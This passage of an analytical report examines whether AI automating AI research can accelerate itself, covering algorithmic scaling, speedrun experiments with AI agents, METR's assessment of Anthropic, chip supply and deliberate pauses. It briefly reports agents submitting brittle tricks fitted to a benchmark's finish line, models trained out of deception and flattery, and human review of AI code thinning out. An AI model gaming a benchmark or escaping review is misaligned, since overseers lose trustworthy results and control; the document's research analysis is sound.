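Historical statistics can't separate the effects of researchers, chips and algorithms because all three improved together. Experiments can change one while holding the others fixed, though usually only in small models.

### Algorithms that need scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the algorithmic efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They took a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones, measuring each time how much more computation the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Each of these components had improved efficiency less than twofold.

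An LSTM, the kind of network that the Transformer replaced, needed 7.9 times as much computation as the fully modern Transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a 100-fold gain, even after adding published estimates for changes they didn't test, such as better data.

They then trained both kinds of network at many sizes, up to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and found that the Transformer's lead grew with scale. At a stricter accuracy target, the LSTM needed 29 times as much computation as the Transformer. The fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training compute multiplies its lead by about 2.4. Old-style and modern Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same rate.

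When extended to the training compute typical of notable models in 2023, the curves give a 352-fold gain from the switch to Transformers. Gundlach and colleagues calculated from published formulas that a better balance between model size and training data multiplies this by 3.7. Improvements that help equally at every scale multiply it by only 2.6. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, and 88 per cent of its doublings come from the first two changes, which depend on scale. For a small training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law gives in ten years.

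The size of these gains is very uncertain, because the curves are extrapolated to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest experiments. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25 per cent moves the total from 3,360 to between 485 and about 36,000. More careful tuning of the LSTM might also narrow its deficit. But scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain throughout the range from 485 to about 36,000.

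### Why fixed hardware would slow software

Suppose a company trains Transformers and never changes its algorithms, but uses about four times as much training compute every year. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against another Transformer. The apparent progress comes from the growth in compute rather than from new ideas, so it would stop if the company's stock of chips stopped growing.

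Past growth in algorithmic efficiency may therefore overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, which uses somewhat different figures for the same experiments, compares the historical path with one on which training compute stays at 10^18 operations. Efficiency doubles every seven months on the historical path and every 13 months at fixed compute. Slowing efficiency growth by that much would lower Ho and Whitfill's λ/β for language models from 1.89 to about 1, before any deduction for experiment compute. Almost all the progress at fixed compute came from one invention, the Transformer.

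The gains from better algorithms might depend even more on scale. Gundlach and colleagues credit mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, with a twofold gain at every scale. Forethought cites two later studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold in large runs, and both found that the gain grows with compute.

A shortage of compute could also stop researchers from recognising good ideas, because a method that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable or even harmful in small ones.

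A fixed stock of chips would slow algorithmic progress less if, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, companies found large-scale algorithms because they expected their compute to keep growing. University groups, which have few chips, already do some work on methods for small runs, and automated researchers with a fixed stock might do much more of it.

Forethought adds that scale dependence makes history a less reliable guide, so forecasts based on it could be too high or too low. If different algorithms become worth finding at each new scale, there might be far more to discover in a software intelligence explosion that began with training runs of 10^32 operations than in one that began at 10^27.

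### A contest on eight chips

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, is a partial test of whether people can keep improving algorithms for small training runs. Contestants compete to train a small language model to a set accuracy in the least time on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026 they reduced the time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. The early records relied mostly on known techniques, but those set from January 2025 onward used mostly original ones and still cut the remaining time by 57 per cent.

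Fixed hardware didn't prevent progress in this contest, and at least one of the discoveries also worked at a much larger scale. Muon, a new method of adjusting the network during training, cut the contest time by 21 per cent, and developers later used it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. But the contest's target is only the level of GPT-2, and a change that saves a second on such a small model may do nothing for a commercial one.

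METR (2026) used the contest to compare the cost of progress by people and by AI agents. Two leading contestants recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together saved 9.8 per cent. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and concluded that people need roughly 16 hours, or $2,500 of labour, for each 1 per cent saved.

That price barely changed while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. In Jones's equation, a constant price means that β is close to zero, so ideas weren't getting harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range. The contestants said that ideas were getting scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate. One told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute," and each had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips in total.

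METR then gave six AI models the code for record 78, which trains a model in about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. At the price METR calculated for human progress, people would have achieved a 4 per cent speedup for $10,000.

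An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it makes as much progress as people do. The agent makes more progress than people on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human labor.

| Assumed cost of a 1% speedup by people | Horizon, Claude Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
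| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even these figures overstate the agents' gains, because the contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Some changes were brittle tricks fitted to the exact finish line, and the maintainer described most of the rest as "fiddling with knobs". However, METR's set-up was wasteful. The agents had 32 chips available throughout, and experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs. METR expects a better set-up to make the same gains cheaper, but not much larger.

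### Apples within reach

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) suggests why running an agent ten times may not yield ten times the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a budget of $1,000. The paper compares algorithmic improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, though slowly. Agents pick faster but can reach only the low ones, so the first agent picks most of the apples a second could reach.

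Let q be the share of apples within the agents' reach. If a company spends x on agents and y on people, and v and u are the rates at which they find apples per unit of spending, then

share of apples left = q e^(−uy − vx) + (1 − q) e^(−uy)

Only y appears in the second term, so spending more on agents does not get any of the high apples picked. In this example, agents can reach 30 per cent of the apples and find them ten times as fast as people do (u = 0.1 and v = 1 per $1,000). The table shows the share of apples picked.

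| Budget | People only | Agents only | Best mix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| $3,000 | 26% | 29% | 34% |
| $10,000 | 63% | 30% | 67% |

The expenditure horizon here is about $3,400, but the company should switch from agents to people after spending only $1,350, because at that point the next dollar buys as much from a person as from an agent.

In this model, each new generation of agents causes a jump in progress, after which people continue at their old pace. Most models by economists instead treat AI as a lasting boost to researchers or as a growing number of additional researchers. The jumps may be hard to see in practice, because companies release models often and people's discoveries can expose new work for agents.

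A result from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fits the model. In March 2026 his agent spent two days trying about 700 changes to his small training project. It found about 20 that worked, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11 per cent. That is several times what METR's agents gained on code that dozens of contestants and a few AI systems had already improved.

Using up the easy improvements slows the loop, but those improvements also make the next agent more capable. Cunningham and Shetty show that progress sustains itself only if there are enough improvements just beyond the agents' current abilities. Suppose capability rises by 10 units. If the improvements this brings within reach raise the next model's capability by another 12, each gain is larger than the last. If they raise it by only 8, and later gains keep shrinking by a fifth, the total gain never exceeds 50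 units.

Nobody has measured that density. The METR results suggest it was low for this contest in mid-2026, but they come from one run per model on one heavily optimised problem. They also don't cover people working with AI, who might do better than people or AI alone.

### Is judgement the scarce input?

If the harder ideas take good judgement to find, automated research could stall for lack of it even with plenty of chips. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested agents on a different kind of research problem. The agents had to train small AI models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, without making them less capable.

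Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on each problem for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and received a score. It could then see the other agents' results before trying again. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap to a perfect score, while the researchers closed 20 per cent.

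Chen and colleagues decline to treat the contest as a direct comparison, because the people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents' score is the best of about 150 attempts and so benefits from luck. Their other experiment is a fairer test of judgement. In it, 30 groups of agents started from a human idea and 30 chose their own direction, and the human ideas didn't help.

Good judgement matters less when testing an idea takes only half an hour on one chip, because 150 attempts take about 75 chip-hours. No company could test 150 ideas in full-sized training runs, so the agents would have to choose among them in advance.

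Models seem much weaker at choosing between research proposals in advance. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which was better in each of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two newer models scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and one scored below it. The rerun suggests that this kind of judgement isn't improving along with models' other skills. It doesn't prove that models are getting worse, because with only 92 pairs, luck can easily shift a score by five points.

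*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. In blind reviews, experts rated the AI proposals almost as highly as the human work for presentation, but much lower for likelihood of success. The models identified the right topics more often than they found workable approaches to them. This problem may not be limited to research. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), 14 models averaged 51 per cent on questions about research decisions, and 58 and 36 per cent on two sets of engineering questions.

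Models do better when they can learn from results as they go. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gives a model a fixed problem and lets it design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent carries out. If the model matches the best human expert with half as much experiment compute, its judgement counts as twice as good. By this measure, the judgement of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5 months), compared with every 14 months before that.

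If this trend continued and carried over to large experiments, better judgement could make up for a fixed stock of hardware for some time. But it may not carry over. In the earlier Anthropic project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, nine agents recovered 97 per cent of the performance lost to weak supervision, at a cost of about $18,000, but their result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

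### The experiment still to be done

No public experiment has varied compute and AI labour independently at the scale of the leading companies. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies to run one by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute, then comparing their progress. Ho and Whitfill had earlier proposed giving researchers random compute budgets and testing whether algorithms found in small runs still work in large ones.

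The simplest version would use the same design as the four-plot experiments on nitrogen and phosphorus. Some teams would get ten times the AI labour, some ten times the compute, some both and some neither. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most chips to the projects they expect to succeed.

If extra AI labour alone produced much faster progress, a fixed stock of chips would slow the loop only a little, and the outcome would depend mainly on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If extra compute helped a great deal but extra labour did almost nothing, automating research would speed up progress only briefly, if at all. If neither helped much without the other, the loop would need more chips to keep going, and its speed would depend on how fast the company could buy them.

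A tenfold difference in labour wouldn't be enough to find a ceiling, because it raises research output by similar amounts whether the elasticity of substitution is 0.71 or 1. A thousandfold difference would separate the two clearly. A company couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it could run that many copies of a model. This is a good reason to use Cunningham and colleagues' cheaper variant, which replaces human labour with AI labour. The company would have to count the chips that run the copies separately from those that run their experiments.

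The teams' discoveries would also need testing in large training runs, which is the expensive part of the trial. Otherwise the trial could favor methods that work only on small models and miss those that work only on large ones. If the gains held up at full scale, companies could do most of their research with small experiments, and AI researchers could run many more of them on the same chips. If the gains shrank, large experiments would remain scarce however efficient the small ones became.

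The cheapest method Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or twice both. Managers probably have a fair idea of what their teams could do with twice as many chips, but their estimates would probably be less reliable for a thousandfold increase in researchers, which none of them has managed.

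## What AI companies' records and staff reveal

Until a company runs such a trial, the best evidence on AI research at full scale comes from the companies' own records. Causes are harder to separate in these records than in an experiment, because staff, chips and AI help all grew at once, but the records cover the self-improvement loop itself.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at the loop is METR's assessment of Anthropic, dated 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's own list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential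 RSI in 2027* (2026), also includes Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use Claude for free.

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR estimates an overall speedup of around two times on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

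The figure depends a good deal on which models are included. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. The unreleased models don't fit that account, and the newest of them raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speedup, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

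Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it may not apply to more complex work. Cunningham and colleagues expected the loop to run fastest on tasks with clear answers, so a doubling there is compatible with a smaller speedup elsewhere.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can check the benchmark arithmetic, but not METR's reasons for thinking AI caused the speedup or its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

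Anthropic's private estimates suggest the same. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

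### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that about 80 per cent of the current acceleration is due to AI, though other causes probably mattered in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation.

That leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli argues that if AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips in the same proportion. His calculation uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

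labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive and the company quadruples its research compute. Progress becomes four times as fast, and based on the exponents, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the speed-up. Applying that share to METR's 80 per cent attributes 44 per cent of the acceleration to AI and 36 per cent to research compute. If the company only doubled its research compute, AI's share would be 57 per cent.

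The dispute is partly about how to count AI's contribution. If Anthropic moved chips into research only because AI had made them more useful there, one could fairly credit AI with the result. Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for a question about limits, because it shows what would happen if no more chips were available. In the example, a fourfold gain in labour with no extra research compute would make progress only 2.1 times as fast.

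A doubling of overall progress also implies that researchers work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that capabilities depend on both training compute and better algorithms. If training compute supplied between a third and a half of earlier progress and still grows at its old rate, algorithms must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. If labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.

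Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold, because faster research has already used up more of the easy ideas. Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain from internal models. Tenfold here means that every researcher thinks, writes and codes ten times as fast, which helps far more than having ten times as many staff. If λ is 0.6, a company would need about 46 times as many people to get the same effect.

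### Why a doubled pace might not last

Cotra's reasoning about easy ideas also explains why faster progress doesn't prove that the loop sustains itself. In Jones's equation, research input has to keep growing just to hold the pace of progress steady. Suppose λ and β are both 0.5, and research input and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year. If AI then doubles the pace but its contribution grows no further, researchers use up ideas faster than growth in their inputs can offset. The pace falls to 1.4 times the original after a year, 1.2 times after two years and 1.1 times after three.

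Over the first year, the pace in this example averages 1.6 times the old pace, within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A single year of fast progress could therefore come from a burst that is already fading.

To keep progress at double the old pace, research input would have to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold. If more staff and chips still triple it each year, AI help has to triple it again. For the pace to keep rising, AI help has to grow even faster. For the acceleration to be self-sustaining, AI help has to do this without new staff or chips, both of which Anthropic has been adding throughout.

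The staff's reports don't settle the matter either. Cunningham and colleagues' threshold was a 15 per cent gain in research productivity per point on the capabilities index. Even taken at face value, the reported twelvefold gain meets this threshold only if the internal models score less than 18 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude Opus 4.8 already scored 16 points above Sonnet.

Cotra expects by default that the acceleration will compound, and a naive extrapolation then gives superintelligence within a year. This is a fair warning about how quickly AI could advance, but it assumes the compounding that is in question. The most relevant evidence is on whether AI's help to researchers is still growing, and Anthropic has published one useful series on that.

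### Eight times as much code

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they used to. It adds that fully autonomous self-improvement has not arrived and is not inevitable. In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold figure implies about research. He compared the second quarter of 2026 with 2021 to 2024. His measure, "researcher uplift", is how much faster all of a researcher's work would have to go to be equally useful.

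Kwa assumes that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI and that AI speeds up nothing else. If coding and the rest of a researcher's work, such as reading, planning and interpreting results, can replace each other to a moderate degree (σ = 1), the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.83. Here σ describes substitution between these two kinds of work, not between labour and compute as before.

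Nobody knows the true σ, but Kwa shows that it hardly matters. If AI makes coding g times as fast, the uplift U and the rise in code output M are

U = [½g^(σ−1) + ½]^(1/(σ−1))

M = g^σ × U^(1−σ)

M is known to be 8, so each value of σ fixes both g and U.

| σ | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
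| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

When σ is low, extra code adds little without other work alongside it, so researchers spend less time coding. Producing eight times the code in that time requires a very large speedup per hour, which leaves them much more time for other work. When σ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, and a modest speedup is enough. The two effects almost cancel, but only because M is close to 7.4, the square of e. If code output rose to 20 times its old level, values of σ from 0.5 to 2 would give uplifts from 3.4 to 6.0.

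In Kwa's calculation, code output could at most double if code and other work were needed in fixed proportions (σ = 0). Even with instant coding, researchers could only move all their time to the other half of the job, which would double both that work and the amount of useful code. Kwa thinks it reasonable that Anthropic's researchers still spend more than 17 per cent of their time coding, which puts σ above 0.5. The part of research that isn't code has therefore not been a hard limit so far. Experiment compute still could be, because Kwa's σ covers only how researchers use their time.

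In Kwa's more realistic version, AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code. If coding time used to be split evenly between the two, an eightfold rise in lines is consistent with a 23-fold speedup on routine code and a 2.8-fold speedup on critical code. The uplift is then about 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 across the mixes he considers plausible.

All this assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI. Adjusting for the middle of that range reduces Anthropic's eightfold rise to 4.4-fold and the uplift to around two. Engineers also write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, and they may spend more time coding because it has become more fun. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion, and some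 give these problems more weight. If AI made code 1.5 times as long and half of it were nearly worthless, the rise would be only 2.7-fold and the uplift 1.6.

Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Kwa's best argument is that AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that period and the newer models weren't much wordier, so wordiness can't explain most of the later rise. His central estimate for the uplift from coding agents is about 2.5, which seems reasonable for mid-2026, though doubts about the code's value leave room for a lower figure. The same series suggests that AI help was still growing in the spring. Code per person grew by a factor of 2.3 in one quarter and 1.4 in the next, but two quarters are too few to show a slowdown.

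### From faster work to faster progress

The measured benefit of AI gets smaller as the measure gets closer to research progress. METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools and asked separately about the speed of their work and its value to their team. Speed can overstate the benefit because people take on extra tasks that AI does quickly but that weren't worth doing before. The table compares the survey's median answers with the figures from Anthropic and Kwa.

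| Measure | Gain |
| --- | --- |
| Code per engineer at Anthropic | 8 times |
| Output, as Anthropic staff reported it in March 2026 | 4 times |
| Speed of work in METR's survey | 3 times |
| Researcher uplift from coding agents, Kwa | 2.5 times |
| Value of work in METR's survey | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Software progress from Kwa's uplift, with research compute unchanged | 1.7 times |

The last row applies Greenblatt's formula to Kwa's central estimate. A good name for the pattern is "lossy self-improvement", the title of a March 2026 essay by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert.

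The table is compatible with METR's finding that overall progress has doubled, because Kwa's figure covers only coding, stops in June, and leaves out the growth in research compute. The table is hard to reconcile with a tenfold uplift, which would require either a great deal of help with work other than coding or a large jump over the summer. Kwa quotes Anthropic's April system card for an early version of Claude Mythos, which described the speedup as mainly in engineering rather than research judgement.

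The self-reports in the table deserve the least trust. In the early-2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had slowed them down by about as much. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report, and found that it provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic meant the survey to show that AI could not yet automate research, but METR objected that research could speed up a lot well before that point.

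### Where work piles up

If coding gets eight times faster and overall progress only doubles, something else must be taking researchers' time or delaying their results. Yet Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz reads the assessment as finding no strong diminishing returns either, but regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

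This is good evidence against a sudden stop in 2027. It is much weaker evidence about a loop on fixed hardware, because Anthropic can buy or reassign chips when experiment compute runs short. The added chips can hide how much a shortage would otherwise slow progress.

Final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

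Coding agents' share of the company's research chips can't rise 100-fold unless it starts at 1 per cent or less. Suppose it rose from 0.1 to 10 per cent in six months. Other uses, including experiments, would lose only about a tenth of their supply, which hardly anyone would notice. But the agents' share would be doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, it would reach 80 per cent within three more months, leaving a fifth of the chips for everything else.

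The rise therefore has to slow soon, however useful the agents are. By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose research labour was entirely AI would do best by giving 55 per cent of its research chips to the AI researchers and keeping 45 per cent for experiments. Beyond that point, it could add AI labour only by getting more chips or more efficient models. This negative feedback acts late, like a theta-logistic with a large θ, so the lack of crowding in today's records would be expected even if the limit were only months away.

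Human review is a more visible negative feedback. If engineers merge eight times as much code but spend the same number of hours checking it, each line gets an eighth of the review time. Anthropic responded to this bottleneck with an automated reviewer, and can relieve it further by having people check less. That would weaken oversight, so the strength of this feedback depends on how much unchecked work a company will accept.

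Training time is harder to avoid. If research moves twice as fast, a model that takes three months to train ends up as far behind the latest methods as one that took six months would have before.

Outsiders may soon be able to follow these shifts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how they allocate compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a way to estimate from outside how much compute five large developers use for research and for inference, including on rented chips. The most relevant measure for the loop is how a company divides its compute between running experiments and running AI researchers. If the AI researchers' share stops growing while chips remain scarce, more AI labour is probably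 no longer worth the compute it uses.

### Deliberate limits

Companies can also slow the loop on purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for an industry-wide pause in AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research.

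The delay may have very little effect on the loop. In a response to Amodei's essay, forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week wait would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 5 to 7 per cent of its length. A likely reason is that smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so the model that Anthropic starts in January can use better methods than one started in November.

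Whether a pause is a feedback depends on how it changes as AI improves. The table gives the total time in months under four policies, assuming capability doubles after every six months of work.

| Policy | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No pause | 60 | 120 |
| One pause of six weeks | 61 | 121 |
| A one-month pause before every doubling | 70 | 140 |
| A pause that lengthens by a month with every doubling | 115 | 330 |

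The single pause only delays growth, like the fire at the chip factory. A month-long pause before every doubling permanently lowers the growth rate, but growth is still exponential because the pause takes the same share of time at every level. The pause that lengthens as capability rises is a negative feedback, and here it slows growth without ever stopping it. If a company refused to go beyond some level of capability until it had solved a safety problem, and never solved it, the pause would cap capability at that level.

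Anthropic's 14-day wait is harder to classify. The older model keeps working during the wait, so the rule adds a two-week delay to the positive loop. In the simple delayed-growth equation from earlier, this delay cuts a growth rate of 2 a year to 1.86, or by 7 per cent, and a rate of 10 a year to 7.5, or by 25 per cent. The wait has little effect now but would slow growth by a larger percentage if the loop sped up, so it would dampen an acceleration. If the growth rate stayed steady, the percentage reduction would stay the same.

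A rule tied to the speed of progress would be a stronger feedback. Anthropic's safety policy includes such a threshold. By Cotra's summary, the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI automating research. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Such a threshold limits the loop only if crossing it leads the company to reduce or slow its work.

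A company also has to notice in time when its models cross the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July, although it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. At twice Anthropic's earlier pace, four months bring as much progress as eight months did before. A rule that responds to past speed therefore lets the system overshoot the intended limit by more when it is growing faster, as crowding does in Hutchinson's equation.

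Competition, however, discourages companies from pausing. When research moves twice as fast, a company that pauses for six weeks loses as much progress as it would have lost in 12 weeks before, and rivals that don't pause keep going. As the loop speeds up, the case for slowing down gets stronger, but so does the temptation to drop the rule.

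## How fast chips, electricity, data and money can grow

The number of chips in existence limits how much AI research companies can do, whatever they decide about pausing. Anthropic can relieve a shortage of compute for experiments today by buying or renting more, but only while the world's supply keeps growing.

### The stock of chips

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold computing power equal to about 20 million Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that this total had tripled in a year.

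Epoch AI has published two growth rates for AI chips. The older one is for the whole stock, which had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The newer one, from October 2026, is for the chips sold each quarter. *AI chips* reports that their computing power has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The stock can't grow faster than sales for long. The table starts from a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, two thirds of them sold in 2025, and doesn't subtract chips that wear out.

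| End of year | Sales grow 2.5-fold a year | Sales stay at their 2025 level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million |
| 2026 | 53 million | 33 million |
| 2027 | 137 million | 47 million |
| 2028 | 345 million | 60 million |

In the middle column, the stock grows 2.7-fold in 2026 and then approaches 2.5-fold growth a year, so the seven-month doubling probably describes the past better than the next few years. If sales stay constant, growth drops to 29 per cent by 2028. Chips, unlike ideas, also wear out. If each lasted six years and sales stayed constant, the stock would eventually level off at six years' output, or 80 million. If factories stopped expanding, they would therefore cap compute, though better chips could raise that cap.

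The leading AI companies have increased their compute faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with a fifth of the world's compute and quadruple their supply every year while the total triples. Their share reaches about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five, and from then on they can grow only as fast as the total.

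These counts may be too pessimistic for a loop that runs on AI researchers. The capacity to run AI agents depends on memory and the links between chips as well as computing speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. The supply of AI labour could therefore grow faster than the supply of experiments.

### Why new chip factories take years

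The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it now takes five to seven years to develop a new generation of chip technology, build the capacity and reach high volume. According to Wei in Focus Taiwan, a factory for an existing technology takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to start mass production.

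Some projects go faster. In October 2026 TSMC announced an extra factory in Tainan that it expects to start mass production in the first half of 2028, presumably because the technology and the industrial site already exist. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of that month's results call, also reports that TSMC has nearly 20 factories under construction and expects to more than double the capacity of its newest production lines in 2027.

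According to the Korean report *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026), TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9 per cent a year, and the company expects shortages to get worse in 2027. AI compute could grow by 150 per cent a year despite this slow growth because AI chips took over production lines from other products and designers got more computation out of each silicon wafer.

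Both of these sources of growth are weakening. High-performance computing, which includes AI chips, already brought in 68 per cent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If it took over the rest of TSMC's business, its revenue would grow by less than half. TSMC's next technology, due in 2028, will fit only about 20 per cent more circuitry onto the same area than the one that entered mass production in late 2025. That is roughly 7 per cent a year, compared with 35 per cent during the half-century of Moore's law. Future growth will have to rely more on new factories and better chip design.

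A factory alone isn't enough either, because processors have to be packaged together with memory. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited customers' growth. Memory is scarce too. Wei mentioned a memory maker's gross margin of 86 per cent, compared with TSMC's 68. ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, had just announced extra capacity for 2028. In July TSMC foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion, but by October it was describing equipment supply as tight.

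TSMC also deliberately limits how fast it expands. Wei believes what each customer says it needs, but says "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. TSMC therefore checks the progress of its customers' data centres before it builds. This caution makes overbuilding less likely but slows TSMC's response to a real surge in demand.

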